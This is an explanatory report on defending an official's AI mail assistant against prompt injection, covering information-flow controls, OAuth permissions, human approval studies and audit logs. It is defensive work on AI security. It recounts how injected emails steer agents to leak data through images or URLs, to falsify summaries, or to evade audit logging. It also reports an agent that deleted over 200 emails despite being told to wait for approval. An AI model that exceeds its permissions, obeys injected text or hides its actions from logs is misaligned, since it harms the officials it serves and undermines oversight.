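The zeros need some qualification. Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field that an attack in the benchmark used, but a ministry wouldn't know in advance which fields an attack would use. They also discounted a few cases, across the different versions, that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks. In some of these, the policy had in fact blocked the action. In others, the attack had changed some text without altering the plan or breaking a confidentiality rule, which could still matter to someone relying on that text.

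Some of the lost usefulness was intentional, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are meant to prevent. Other failures occurred because the model sometimes confused the names of hidden items. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a better reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. Both models date from 2024, so a current model would probably do even better.

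### Letting the attacker choose the model's answers

Tests with fixed attacks can be misleading, as the adaptive attacks on filters showed. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to FIDES for agents that operate a web browser, avoids this problem by letting the attacker choose what the model writes whenever it has read untrusted text. A real attacker would have to find wording that produced the same output, so no wording could give them more control over the model than they have in the test.

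Tests of the SPIDES defense used 28 linked websites built for the purpose, 56 attacks and five leading models. None of the attacks succeeded against SPIDES, while a defense that tracks only which website data came from let through 53% to 73% of them, depending on the model. SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of ordinary tasks.

This is much stronger evidence than a low success rate for known attacks, but it depends on website operators marking which parts of each page are private and which come from other users, and on the user listing the operators she trusts. Zverev and colleagues created correct labels for all 28 of their sites. An assistant reading the ambassador's profile on the open web would usually have no such labels, and SPIDES treats everything on an unlisted site as untrusted.

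### What the extra steps cost

Dividing work between models makes an assistant slower and more expensive. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that FIDES, using GPT-4o, processed 1.3 to 1.8 times as much input text as an ordinary planner with the same checks. The study also tested a planner that takes the rules into account so that it needs fewer approvals. With OpenAI's o4-mini, that planner averaged 7.3 to 12.3 turns per task, depending on the type of task, compared with 3.4 to 8.0 for FIDES. An office might accept a few more turns if they saved the private secretary an interruption.

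Costs can grow much faster when the agent operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that 17 such tasks, with up to five attempts at each, cost $5.40 in model fees with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES, or about $0.32 and $4.47 a task. FIDES used over 17 times as much input, probably because it sends the planner a growing record of the task at every step. Mail and calendar connectors return short pieces of text, so these figures are a poor guide to what a minister's daily brief would cost.

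### Who decides what to trust?

Microsoft has begun to offer information-flow control to software developers. In May 2026 it added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. It has also worked with GitHub on experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant. Neither product is the Copilot in Outlook that EchoLeak and ReLeak attacked, but a ministry with its own developers could use Agent Framework to build a mail assistant.

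Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the toolkit treats a tool's data as trusted and public unless it is labelled. If a developer connected the deputy minister's mailbox and forgot to label its contents, the checks would let a stranger's instructions through. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted and private would be safer, and Microsoft has asked developers whether they want that default.

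Even careful labelling is difficult in a ministry because mail from colleagues, which a developer might reasonably trust, can contain text from outsiders. The email thread in Thursday's brief included quoted replies from officials on the other side, and the desk officer's note included paragraphs from the press. If the software trusts the whole thread because a colleague sent the latest message, it also trusts the outsiders' words, but distrusting anything an outsider might have touched would mean distrusting most of her mailbox.

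Restrictions also accumulate as the assistant reads, which specialists call label creep. Once it has read all eight items for the brief, its context window is untrusted and the deputy minister may be the only person allowed to read the result. The assistant can show her the brief, but it needs permission to share it with the private secretary or confirm a time with the embassy.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how label creep spreads through groups of connected agents. The number of agents, how they were connected and how tools were distributed among them strongly affected how much work the restrictions prevented. Better arrangements reduced the problem, but none removed it. The researchers conclude that such systems also need safe ways to lift restrictions, so somebody has to decide when to lift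 them.

Starting a new session for each task would help in the deputy minister's office. After the assistant has written her brief, it doesn't need to keep the journalist's email in its context when she asks it to book a car.

FIDES tracks the data in a message but deliberately doesn't track what someone could infer from the fact that the assistant sent it. If the deputy minister tells the assistant to confirm dinner only if her private notes show that the talks are going well, the embassy can infer something about her notes from the confirmation. Costa and colleagues judged that the further restrictions needed to prevent this leak would block too many ordinary actions.

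### A false summary breaks no flow rule

Flow rules control where data goes and what causes an action, but they don't check whether a summary is accurate. If a stranger's email makes a quarantined model leave the most important paragraph out of its summary for the deputy minister, every check still passes, because she is allowed to read the summary and the assistant takes no other action. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the model return an empty summary of three messages.

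A policy could block the assistant from showing an official anything based on untrusted text, but she would then get no summaries of outside mail. The software could instead mark which parts of a brief came from outsiders, so she would know what to check, though not whether it was true.

The map-reduce pattern can limit the damage by processing each document separately. The model that summarised the journalist's email would never receive the fisheries report, so his email couldn't reverse the report's recommendation. Ordinary software could then place the eight summaries side by side, each with a link to the original. A hidden instruction in the report itself could still falsify the report's own summary. The assistant would also be less useful to the deputy minister, because no model would compare the documents for her.

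Using a separate, quarantined model to read email also makes data theft harder. A model that reads only the attacker's email has no private material to reveal, unlike Copilot in EchoLeak. But if the software also gives the model the official's private notes, perhaps to draft a reply, the email can affect how the model uses them.

### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing connections

Flow checks work only if every action passes through them. An assistant that writes and runs its own code may bypass these checks, so the code also needs a sandbox. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend running the code in a separate environment with only the connections it needs, which would be none for a program that adds up a column of figures.

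A sandbox doesn't check what passes through the connections it allows. If it permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can make the assistant send private data in a plausible-looking email, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. A flow check could block that email based on its contents or recipient. A mail assistant that runs code needs both protections because they cover different failures.

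Sandboxes themselves can fail. In August 2026 Lahav showed with ChatMate that an attacker could escape Copilot's sandbox and keep questioning the victim's assistant.

Limits on outgoing connections have to cover the assistant's answers too. By default, FIDES treats showing an answer to the user as harmless, which would leave open the image route that EchoLeak used. Microsoft suggests treating any link to an unapproved site as a public channel, so the flow rule applies to it as it would to an email. That still wouldn't cover an approved site that forwards requests, as Teams did.

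Meta suggests a different limit for an assistant that arranges travel. The assistant may open web addresses it received from trusted sources, but not addresses it has composed itself. It then couldn't leak text from the deputy minister's mailbox by adding it to the end of an address, which is the method used in ShadowLeak. It could still open the conference page that her private secretary had sent.

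### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has built limits of this kind into Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes it as a setting for people who need more protection against advanced threats. Most users don't need it, according to the announcement, but a deputy foreign minister plausibly does.

The setting makes no attempt to stop a hidden instruction from reaching the model. It tries to prevent the last step of a theft by closing the routes through which data could leave. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, it makes these changes:

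- ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date.
- Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on its own, are unavailable.
- ChatGPT may not show pictures in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web.
- It can't download files for analysis, although users can still upload their own.
- Code that it writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, can't use the network.

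Reading a stored copy sends nothing to the website's owner, because the request stays inside OpenAI's network. Lockdown Mode would also have blocked ShadowLeak, which depended on Deep Research.

For personal and small business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access and changes to outside services when these conflict with its protections. In workspaces managed by an organisation, it doesn't automatically disable every connected app. The administrator chooses which apps each person may use and whether those apps can make changes or only read. A ministry could therefore switch on Lockdown Mode and still leave the deputy minister's AI assistant able to send mail.

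OpenAI advises administrators to allow changes in an app, even a trusted one, only if they are sure an attacker couldn't see the result. By that standard, the assistant might add a private reminder to an official's calendar, but it shouldn't invite an outside guest. OpenAI rates reading from a trusted app as medium risk because the app contains data an attacker could try to steal, even if it offers no way to send that data out.

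In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT still keeps its memory between conversations, and OpenAI can still use conversations for training if the account's other settings allow it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps its network access. A user with a personal account can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which an official might do if she needs current news and ChatGPT gives her outdated results.

OpenAI doesn't promise that Lockdown Mode will stop all data from leaving. Data could still get out through an enabled app, an unforeseen combination of features or a new technique. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file can also still make ChatGPT give the deputy minister a wrong answer.

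## What should the assistant be permitted to do, and when should a person approve?

An official's assistant should have only the access its tasks require, and a person should approve the few irreversible actions. Both are difficult in practice because the permissions that Microsoft and Google offer are broader than most tasks require, and people tend to approve whatever appears in a software prompt.

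### How an assistant gets its access

Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace issue access tokens through a standard called OAuth. The application asks for a list of permissions, called scopes, and the token covers only those. Microsoft's scope for reading mail, for example, is Mail.Read.

The same scope grants different access depending on whether it is a delegated or an application permission (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Permissions*). A delegated permission lets the application act for a signed-in user and reach only what that user can reach. An application permission lets it act under its own identity, with no user signed in. If the deputy foreign minister's assistant has Mail.Read as a delegated permission, it can read her mailbox. If it has Mail.Read as an application permission, it can read every mailbox in the ministry unless an administrator limits it to particular ones.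 Mail.Send as an application permission would let it send mail as anyone who works there.

Delegated access is therefore safer for one official's assistant, but the assistant uses her rights, so the mail server treats its actions as hers. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for identifying agents, points out that ordinary OAuth tokens carry no record of who passed authority to whom.

The ministry could instead give the assistant its own ordinary account and share one mail folder and the calendar with it, as it might for a new member of staff. The assistant's messages would then come from its own address, and an embassy would be less likely to read them as her government's position. Anyone who stole its token would get only what the office had shared. But somebody would have to keep moving the right mail into that folder.

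The other question is who may approve an app's access. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) announced that, by late November 2025, its standard policy would let only administrators give new third-party apps access to an organisation's mail. Microsoft (2026) extended the policy to contacts and tasks in summer 2026, with an exception for approved mail programs. Organisations that had written their own policies kept them. Users who had already connected an app kept the connection, so one that a diary secretary approved in summer 2025 may still work.

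Google's default is more open. Users can connect any third-party app unless an administrator changes the setting, according to Google's guide for administrators. The administrator can block unapproved apps, limit an app to specific scopes, or restrict Gmail as a whole, which cancels the tokens of apps the organisation hasn't approved.

Administrators sometimes have little information for judging an app. Longo and colleagues collected more than 8,000 apps for Microsoft 365 and could find both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Many of those requested broader access than their stated purpose seemed to need.

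### Scopes are wider than tasks

The deputy minister's office had to give the assistant access to her whole mailbox so that it could read the few emails it needed for Thursday's brief. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) attributes this to the design of permission scopes, which cover a kind of operation rather than the particular operation a task requires. Microsoft offers narrower permissions for its Teams chat service, where someone who owns two teams can give an app access to only one of them. But its mail scopes can't be limited to one folder or correspondent. The closest option is Mail.ReadBasic, which lets an app see senders and subject lines but not the text or attachments.

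A permission that lets an assistant write drafts may also allow other actions, depending on the company. Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite lets an app create drafts and delete mail, but not send it. Google's gmail.compose lets an app both create drafts and send them. An assistant sold as "drafts only" could therefore delete the deputy minister's mail on Microsoft's system or send messages in her name on Google's.

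Developers also often ask for more permissions than they need. Veryfront's *Microsoft Outlook* describes a connector that links AI agents to Outlook. Its set-up instructions list permissions to read, change and send mail, open shared mailboxes, edit the calendar, and stay connected when the user isn't using the app (offline_access). *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to connectors, gives as a typical example a mail summariser that can also send or delete mail. It adds that connectors gain permissions with each new feature and keep them when the feature is removed.

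Software can't always work out the smallest set of permissions a task needs, because there may not be a single smallest set. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For 30% to 33% of the Microsoft tasks, at least two sets of permissions would work, neither contained the other, and nothing smaller would work. The same was true of about 3% of the Google tasks. For example, to list a company's web analytics accounts, an assistant could use either a read-only permission that reaches three services or an editing permission that reaches two. Which is safer depends on whether the organisation worries more about leaks or about unwanted changes.

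Language models sometimes choose poorly between such options. Xu had six leading models pick from lists of sufficient permissions, and in 22% of 1,708 decisions they took one that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's measures of risk. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a test in which six of 11 agents used a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. A ministry should choose the permissions itself before the assistant starts work.

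### A permission table for the deputy minister's office

The scope names below are Microsoft's and Google's, in that order. The last two columns are judgments for this one hypothetical office.

| Task | Least access | Does a person approve? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise mail | Mail.Read or gmail.readonly | No | The mailbox doesn't change, but the provider has received the text |
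| Find a meeting time | Free and busy times; failing that, a read-only calendar | No | Nothing to undo |
| Draft a reply | Nothing extra if a person pastes the text into an email; otherwise Mail.ReadWrite or gmail.compose | Only before it goes out | Yes, by deleting the draft |
| Send inside the ministry | Mail.Send or gmail.send, with a separate limit on recipients | Yes, except for fixed routine notices | Occasionally, if the mail system can recall it unread |
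| Send outside, including invitations | The same, with a list of approved addresses | Always | No |
| Delete mail | Mail.ReadWrite or gmail.modify | Yes, after seeing the list of messages | Usually, until the trash is emptied |
| Change mail rules | None | A person makes the change herself | The rule, yes; mail it has already forwarded, no |

Finding a meeting time is the safest task in the table if the assistant sees only when people are free or busy, because that data has no titles or notes where an outsider could put an instruction. Full calendar access on Google, by contrast, includes permission to "permanently delete every accessible calendar", according to *Google Workspace · OAuth*, a developer's list of scopes.

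A scope that lets the assistant send mail to a colleague also lets it send mail to an embassy. The ministry has to enforce that difference elsewhere, in its mail system or with the flow checks described in the previous section. A scope mostly determines which tools the assistant can see. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege has to apply at this level and others, including whom the assistant may write to and how much data each tool returns.

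Google advises developers to request the broadest Gmail scope only if their app must erase messages without putting them in the trash first. An official's assistant does not need to do this.

Mail rules need the strictest controls because they can forward mail automatically, as in the theft from Greece's top military body. Microsoft's description of MailboxSettings.ReadWrite says it doesn't include permission to send mail. This could mislead an administrator, because a forwarding rule created with this permission still sends mail out.

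The tasks can also use separate tokens. The office could connect one read-only assistant for briefs and another that can send but never opens outside mail. A hidden instruction in the supposed journalist's email would then reach an assistant that can't send anything.

### Two accidents without an attacker

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved, but it deleted more than 200 emails, TechBriefly (2026) reports. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

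The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, according to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*. This process shortens the earlier part of a conversation so that the rest fits in the context window. Dataconomy reports that compaction removed her safety instruction, so the model could no longer follow it.

Read-only access would have prevented the accident. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent didn't need permission to delete email. If it had lacked that permission, the mail server would have rejected every attempt to delete. The case also shows that an office needs a way to stop an assistant that ignores instructions, such as cancelling its access token from another device.

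The other accident involved Microsoft's own product, Copilot. Organisations can label emails as confidential and set data-loss rules that keep Copilot away from them. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that on 21 January 2026 Microsoft identified a fault that let Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails anyway. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes the fault to a code error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft has since deployed a fix, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

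These folders hold the user's own messages, so the fault mainly exposed them to an AI system rather than to a stranger. But an official's drafts can be more sensitive than her inbox, because they include positions she considered and decided not to send.

The fault was in the software that was supposed to obey the labels, so a stricter label would not have helped. Labels also have gaps when the software works correctly. Content that they keep from Copilot in some Office apps stays available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*. The setting that would have prevented this accident is one that denies Copilot all access to the mailbox. An office that finds this too restrictive could keep its confidential correspondence in a second mailbox that Copilot can't open.

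### Do people read what they approve?

Requiring approval works only if the person notices the bad request among the good ones. The largest test of this so far comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

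An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Having a person review the commands as well would have helped little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 that the check let through.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The testers also worked on an artificial project, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. A private secretary who knows the embassy and the fisheries talks should do better than the testers, though how much better is unknown.

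Smaller studies describe the same habit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read approval requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't show what the action would do.

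*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a setting closer to an official's office. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that handled mail, a calendar and a trip. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

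If the deputy minister's office sends 40 messages a day, a person who spends eight seconds approving each one will finish in just over five minutes, but eight seconds is not enough to check a letter to an ambassador. Spending two minutes on each message would take 80 minutes a day, which many offices would struggle to find.

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that staff and budget cuts made keeping a human in the loop "untenable", according to Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026). He wanted agents to do the work and report back, but with "minimal privileges, minimal role" and continuous monitoring. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of human oversight and compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun. Rojas was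 talking about his department's systems in general. His argument applies less to a deputy minister's private office, where checking her letters is already part of some people's jobs, than to a small ministry or a minister who runs an assistant alone.

### Fewer and more specific approvals

People often reply that approval fails when users are asked for it dozens of times a day, but would still work if reserved for a few irreversible acts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, proposes that approval requests show whether the user can reverse the action, and include a stronger warning or a second confirmation if she can't.

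Some evidence supports this. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its single requests, though they may reject a plan because they would have done the job differently, not because they noticed a danger. The share of testers who declined to approve a dangerous command fell from 17% to 5% over a long session, which also suggests that people would pay more attention to each request if there were fewer. But even at the start, about five out of six testers approved the command.

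Yan's results are less encouraging. One group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They saw an average of 10.9 approval requests instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the actions they hadn't asked for. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually approved the action.

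| Unrequested action | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by people asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

The second group's percentages leave out participants who had chosen "never" or "allow" for that kind of action, and those who chose "never" would probably have refused. Yan also added participants to this group after the initial random assignment. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that cutting the number of requests is enough. Both groups did distinguish between actions and were most reluctant to approve the public post. But even in the stricter group, about a third approved a permanent deletion that nobody had requested.

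None of these studies tested the arrangement an official's office would want, in which someone who knows the subject reviews a handful of approvals a day. The evidence supports using approval as an extra safeguard for actions the office has decided to permit, but not granting a dangerous permission on the assumption that a person will catch every misuse.

An approval request should also show exactly what the person is approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves users "essentially guessing". For an outgoing email, the private secretary needs to see the full address, the exact text and every attachment. Ordinary software should take these from the tool call, because a manipulated model may repeat the attacker's false data in its explanation. The secretary should also be able to limit her approval, for instance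 to this message and this address only. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often when the software made it easy.

### Aides who share the mailbox

The deputy minister's settings don't cover everyone who can read her mail. Her private secretary and diary secretary may have access to her mailbox from their own accounts, and either could connect an assistant she has never heard of.

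Microsoft's advice on whether users can give an app access to other people's information is confusing. Its help page on consent says they can't, but its permission list includes Mail.Read.Shared, which lets an app read all the mail its user can open, "including their own and shared mail". Mail.Send.Shared lets it send mail on behalf of others. If the private secretary can open the deputy minister's inbox, the secretary's AI assistant can open it too if it has Mail.Read.Shared.

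Commercial connectors do request this kind of access. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* describes one that asks every user for permission to read and change shared mail, although it uses the permission only if a particular setting is on. An aide who wanted help with her own inbox would therefore also give the connector permission to read and change any mail the deputy minister shares with her. If someone later switched the setting on, the connector would already have the permission it needed.

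Another permission, *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite.Shared*, lets an app change the text of existing emails, including those in shared mailboxes. No aide's assistant should have it, because an altered email from an embassy could mislead everyone who later relied on it.

The ministry should therefore apply the same limits to every account that can open the official's mailbox. Its administrators can list those accounts, check which apps are connected to each, and cancel any app connections that nobody has approved, including those made before Microsoft tightened its policy. Google Workspace lets administrators set different rules for different units of an organisation, so a ministry that uses it could put the deputy minister and her aides in one unit with stricter rules.

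Former aides' access needs checking too. A diary secretary who moved to another department last year may still have access to the mailbox, and so may any AI assistant she connected to it.

These controls cover only software connections. An aide under pressure can still copy an email into a chatbot by hand, which requires no permission from the mail system. She is more likely to do that if the office hasn't given her an approved assistant.

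## Can an investigator reconstruct what the assistant did?

An investigator can usually find out which emails an assistant opened and which it sent, if the logs are complete and haven't expired. It is much harder to prove which email made the assistant act, and a false summary may leave no sign that anything went wrong.

### Four questions after a leak

Suppose a newspaper prints the ministry's briefing note on fishing rights two days after the assistant prepared the deputy foreign minister's brief. An investigator who suspects someone hijacked the assistant would start with the audit logs, which record who or what read, changed or sent which item, and when.

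| Question | What the logs have to contain |
|---|---|
| Which message triggered the action? | Everything in the context window at that moment, and a link from the action to the text behind it |
| What did the assistant read? | An identifier and a time for each item |
| What left the ministry, and where did it go? | The recipient, text and attachments of each message, and any web address that the assistant or its answer caused a computer to open |
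| Did the user or the assistant decide? | The user's exact request, the tool call, and any approval, including what the screen showed |

To reconstruct what the assistant did, an investigator has to combine records from the assistant, the mailbox and the network, often by matching their timestamps, because no single log holds all the information.

### What Microsoft 365 records

If an organisation has auditing switched on, Microsoft 365 creates a record each time someone uses Copilot. According to Microsoft, this record names the user, the app and the model, and lists the emails, files and other items that Copilot opened. It can also show each item's confidentiality label and whether Copilot read, created or changed the item. The record also shows whether Copilot searched the web.

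Each item can also have a yes-or-no flag for prompt injection. An investigator could go straight from a "yes" to the suspicious email, but the flag can only mark attacks that Microsoft's software recognised. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier, so a similar attack would probably be marked "no".

The audit record gives reference numbers for the request and the answer, but not their text. The text is in separate compliance records in the user's mailbox, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains.

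MailItemsAccessed, the mailbox log that exposed Storm-0558, no longer requires a premium licence. It now comes with Microsoft's E3 business licence and higher tiers, according to NVISO's *What Did the Attacker Read?* (2025).

How long these records last depends on the licence and the type of record. Microsoft's premium audit service keeps mailbox and file records for a year, but most others for 180 days unless an administrator sets a longer period. Copilot's records appear to fall under the 180-day limit. The hackers who copied 284 mostly Ukrainian inboxes were active for about 18 months before anyone found them, and by then a 180-day log would have contained nothing from the first year.

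Microsoft can also log the use of other companies' AI tools, but only if the customer turns this on and pays for each record. A ministry that hasn't done so may have no central record of what a diary secretary's unofficial AI assistant did.

### What Google Workspace records

Gmail's log records each message that Gemini opens on a user's behalf, according to Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025). Google's *Schema for Gmail logs in BigQuery* shows that the log also records sent messages, recipients' addresses and attachment names.

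A separate log covers the use of Gemini. According to Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events*, it records the type of action (such as summarising a thread), the app, and the part of the screen where the user started. It doesn't record the request, the answer or the identifiers of any emails. If the deputy minister made three requests within a minute, the investigator might not be able to tell which of them led Gemini to open the journalist's email.

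Google keeps both logs for six months. Administrators can't change that period, but they can export Gmail's log to their own database. Google also warns that, in rare cases, an event may never appear.

Different retention rules apply to the text of conversations. For Gemini inside Gmail and other Workspace apps, Google lets administrators choose how long to keep conversations, from 90 days to indefinitely. Users can delete their conversations unless an administrator forbids it. A ministry should forbid it for senior officials, because an intruder in an official's account could otherwise delete the evidence. For the separate Gemini app, administrators have been able to place a legal hold on conversations since June 2026, as Google (2026) announced.

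### The files missing from Copilot's log

On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a company that sells security training, was testing a new product that used Copilot's audit log. He noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing which file it had opened. He could make this happen by asking Copilot not to link to the file. He points out in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that an employee leaving to start a competing company could have used this to read company documents undetected.

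Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which rated it "important" and scheduled the full fix for 17 August. By his account, Microsoft declined to give it a public vulnerability number because customers didn't have to install anything. On 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to notify customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had already described the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

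The fix seems to work. When Office 365 for IT Pros made the same kind of request afterwards, the record listed the files. But the fix didn't restore file names missing from older records. Microsoft's reason for not giving the flaw a number makes less sense for a log than for most software, because customers who had nothing to install might still have needed to reopen an investigation that had relied on the log.

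Korman's finding also suggests that the log entry depended partly on what the model put in its answer. That would be a serious weakness during a hijack, because an attacker can influence the answer. The EchoLeak email, for instance, included an instruction to Copilot not to mention it. The software that fetches each item should write the log entry, because instructions in an email can't stop it from doing so.

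A second gap affected Copilot Studio, which organisations use to build their own agents. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August 2025 four kinds of administrative change left no record. Someone with editing rights could remove an agent's login requirement and switch off its conversation log without a trace of either change. Microsoft fixed the logging for all four by early October, but in November Datadog found that two were again not being recorded. In March 2026 Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem.

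Pistachio and Datadog both sell security products, but anyone with a test account can repeat their method. A ministry could run the test every month by having an assistant open a known file and checking that a log entry for it appears.

### Who acted, the official or her assistant?

If an assistant uses the deputy minister's own identity, the messages it sends look like hers in the log. What it reads is easier to distinguish from what she reads, because Gmail's log names Gemini as the application and Microsoft gives Copilot's activity its own type of record. But Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists the user as the "actor" for anything "initiated or assisted by Gemini", so the actor's name alone doesn't show whether the user or Gemini initiated an action.

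If an embassy received an email saying "agreed", it could matter a great deal whether an official or the assistant had written it. The ministry would want to show that no person had written it, and the embassy might suspect an excuse.

Giving the assistant its own identity makes it easier to prove what the assistant did. In August 2026 Google began doing this in Workspace Studio, a tool for building automated tasks called flows. Quinney (2026) explains in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* that each flow gets only the permissions it needs, and that the log shows both that the flow acted and on whose authority. Log entries in Gmail and Drive include the flow's identifier and its owner. For now this applies only to newly created flows, according to Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration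 use cases* (2026).

Entra, Microsoft's identity system, also marks whether an agent was involved in a logged event, including when the agent has its own user account. Administrators can filter the list of sign-ins to show only those by agents.

If the assistant's identity is separate from the official's, an investigator can list everything the assistant did, and an administrator can cut off its access without locking the official out of her mailbox. But the identity doesn't show whether the assistant was following her request or instructions in a stranger's email.

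### Tracing an action back to its source

To find out what triggered an action, an investigator needs a provenance record, which links each action to the text that led to it. Agent 365, Microsoft's paid service for managing agents, provides part of this. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 observability concepts*, the service treats a user message and the agent's reply as one run and records the model calls and tool calls in between as linked steps. The record can include the input and output text, but for agents built outside Microsoft's own tools, the developer decides what to send. Microsoft deletes the data after 30 days and stores nothing from before the customer signed up.

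Linked steps show the order of events but not their cause. In the deputy minister's case, they would show that the assistant had read eight items before it sent the briefing note, and any of the eight could have prompted it. A full provenance record would also need to:

- identify the author of each passage, even within one email thread
- keep that information when a model summarises the passage or stores it in memory
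- attach it to each part of a tool call, such as the recipient's address
- save a copy of anything that might change, such as a web page

CaMeL and FIDES already produce labels like these to decide whether to allow an action. If they also saved the labels, an investigator could see that an address had come from a stranger's email.

An ordinary assistant has no such labels, but the investigator could run an experiment, much as AttriGuard does before a tool call. She would rerun the last step many times with all eight items, then many times with each item removed in turn. If the assistant sent the note in 18 of 20 runs with the journalist's email and in none of 20 without it, the email was almost certainly part of the cause. She would need the complete context window and the same version of the model, which the provider may have retired. The result wouldn't prove an attack, because a real journalist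 might have asked politely for the note and the assistant might have misjudged what it was allowed to do.

### Thursday's brief in an invented log

This log depends on the office having given the assistant its own identity and permission to send mail. It leaves out five of the eight items.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 18:02:05 | Deputy minister submits request 311 |
| 18:02:09 | Assistant reads calendar entry for Thursday, 10:00 |
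| 18:02:14 | Assistant reads email 4471 from an outside address, "Ahead of Thursday" |
| 18:02:20 | Assistant reads briefing note on fishing rights |
| 18:02:31 | Assistant sends email 4490 to the same outside address, with one attachment |
| 18:02:44 | Assistant returns answer 311 |

The entry at 18:02:31 should raise an alarm, because the assistant has sent a file to someone the ministry has never written to. An investigator could then see from the stored text of request 311 that the deputy minister had asked only for a brief.

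If the email had instead made the assistant leave the embassy's latest offer out of the brief, the log would contain every line except that one and would look exactly like the log of a brief nobody had tampered with. An investigator could compare the stored answer with the eight items, but nothing in the log would give her a reason to. Data theft through a picture address, as in EchoLeak, would be just as hard to see in the log, though the request for the picture might appear in the ministry's record of web traffic, if it keeps one.

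The private secretary could check a random sample of briefs against their sources. If she checked one in 20, a single false brief would still have a 95% chance of getting through, though she would probably catch at least one in a long campaign.

### Why the alarm comes too late

In the invented log, the note is sent 26 seconds after the deputy minister's request. Google's log entries for Gemini usually appear within a couple of minutes, while those for Calendar can take a couple of hours. Microsoft has said its audit records take between 30 minutes and 24 hours to appear. An alarm that depends on these logs would therefore go off after the note had been sent.

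After a theft, an administrator could use the log to prevent another. In Workspace Studio, a log entry links directly to a page where the administrator can suspend all flows or remove particular permissions from one of them. To stop the first email, software has to check the action before it happens, for example with a flow rule or a request for approval. Studio also has classifiers that halt a flow if they detect an injected instruction, but like other classifiers, they can miss an attack.

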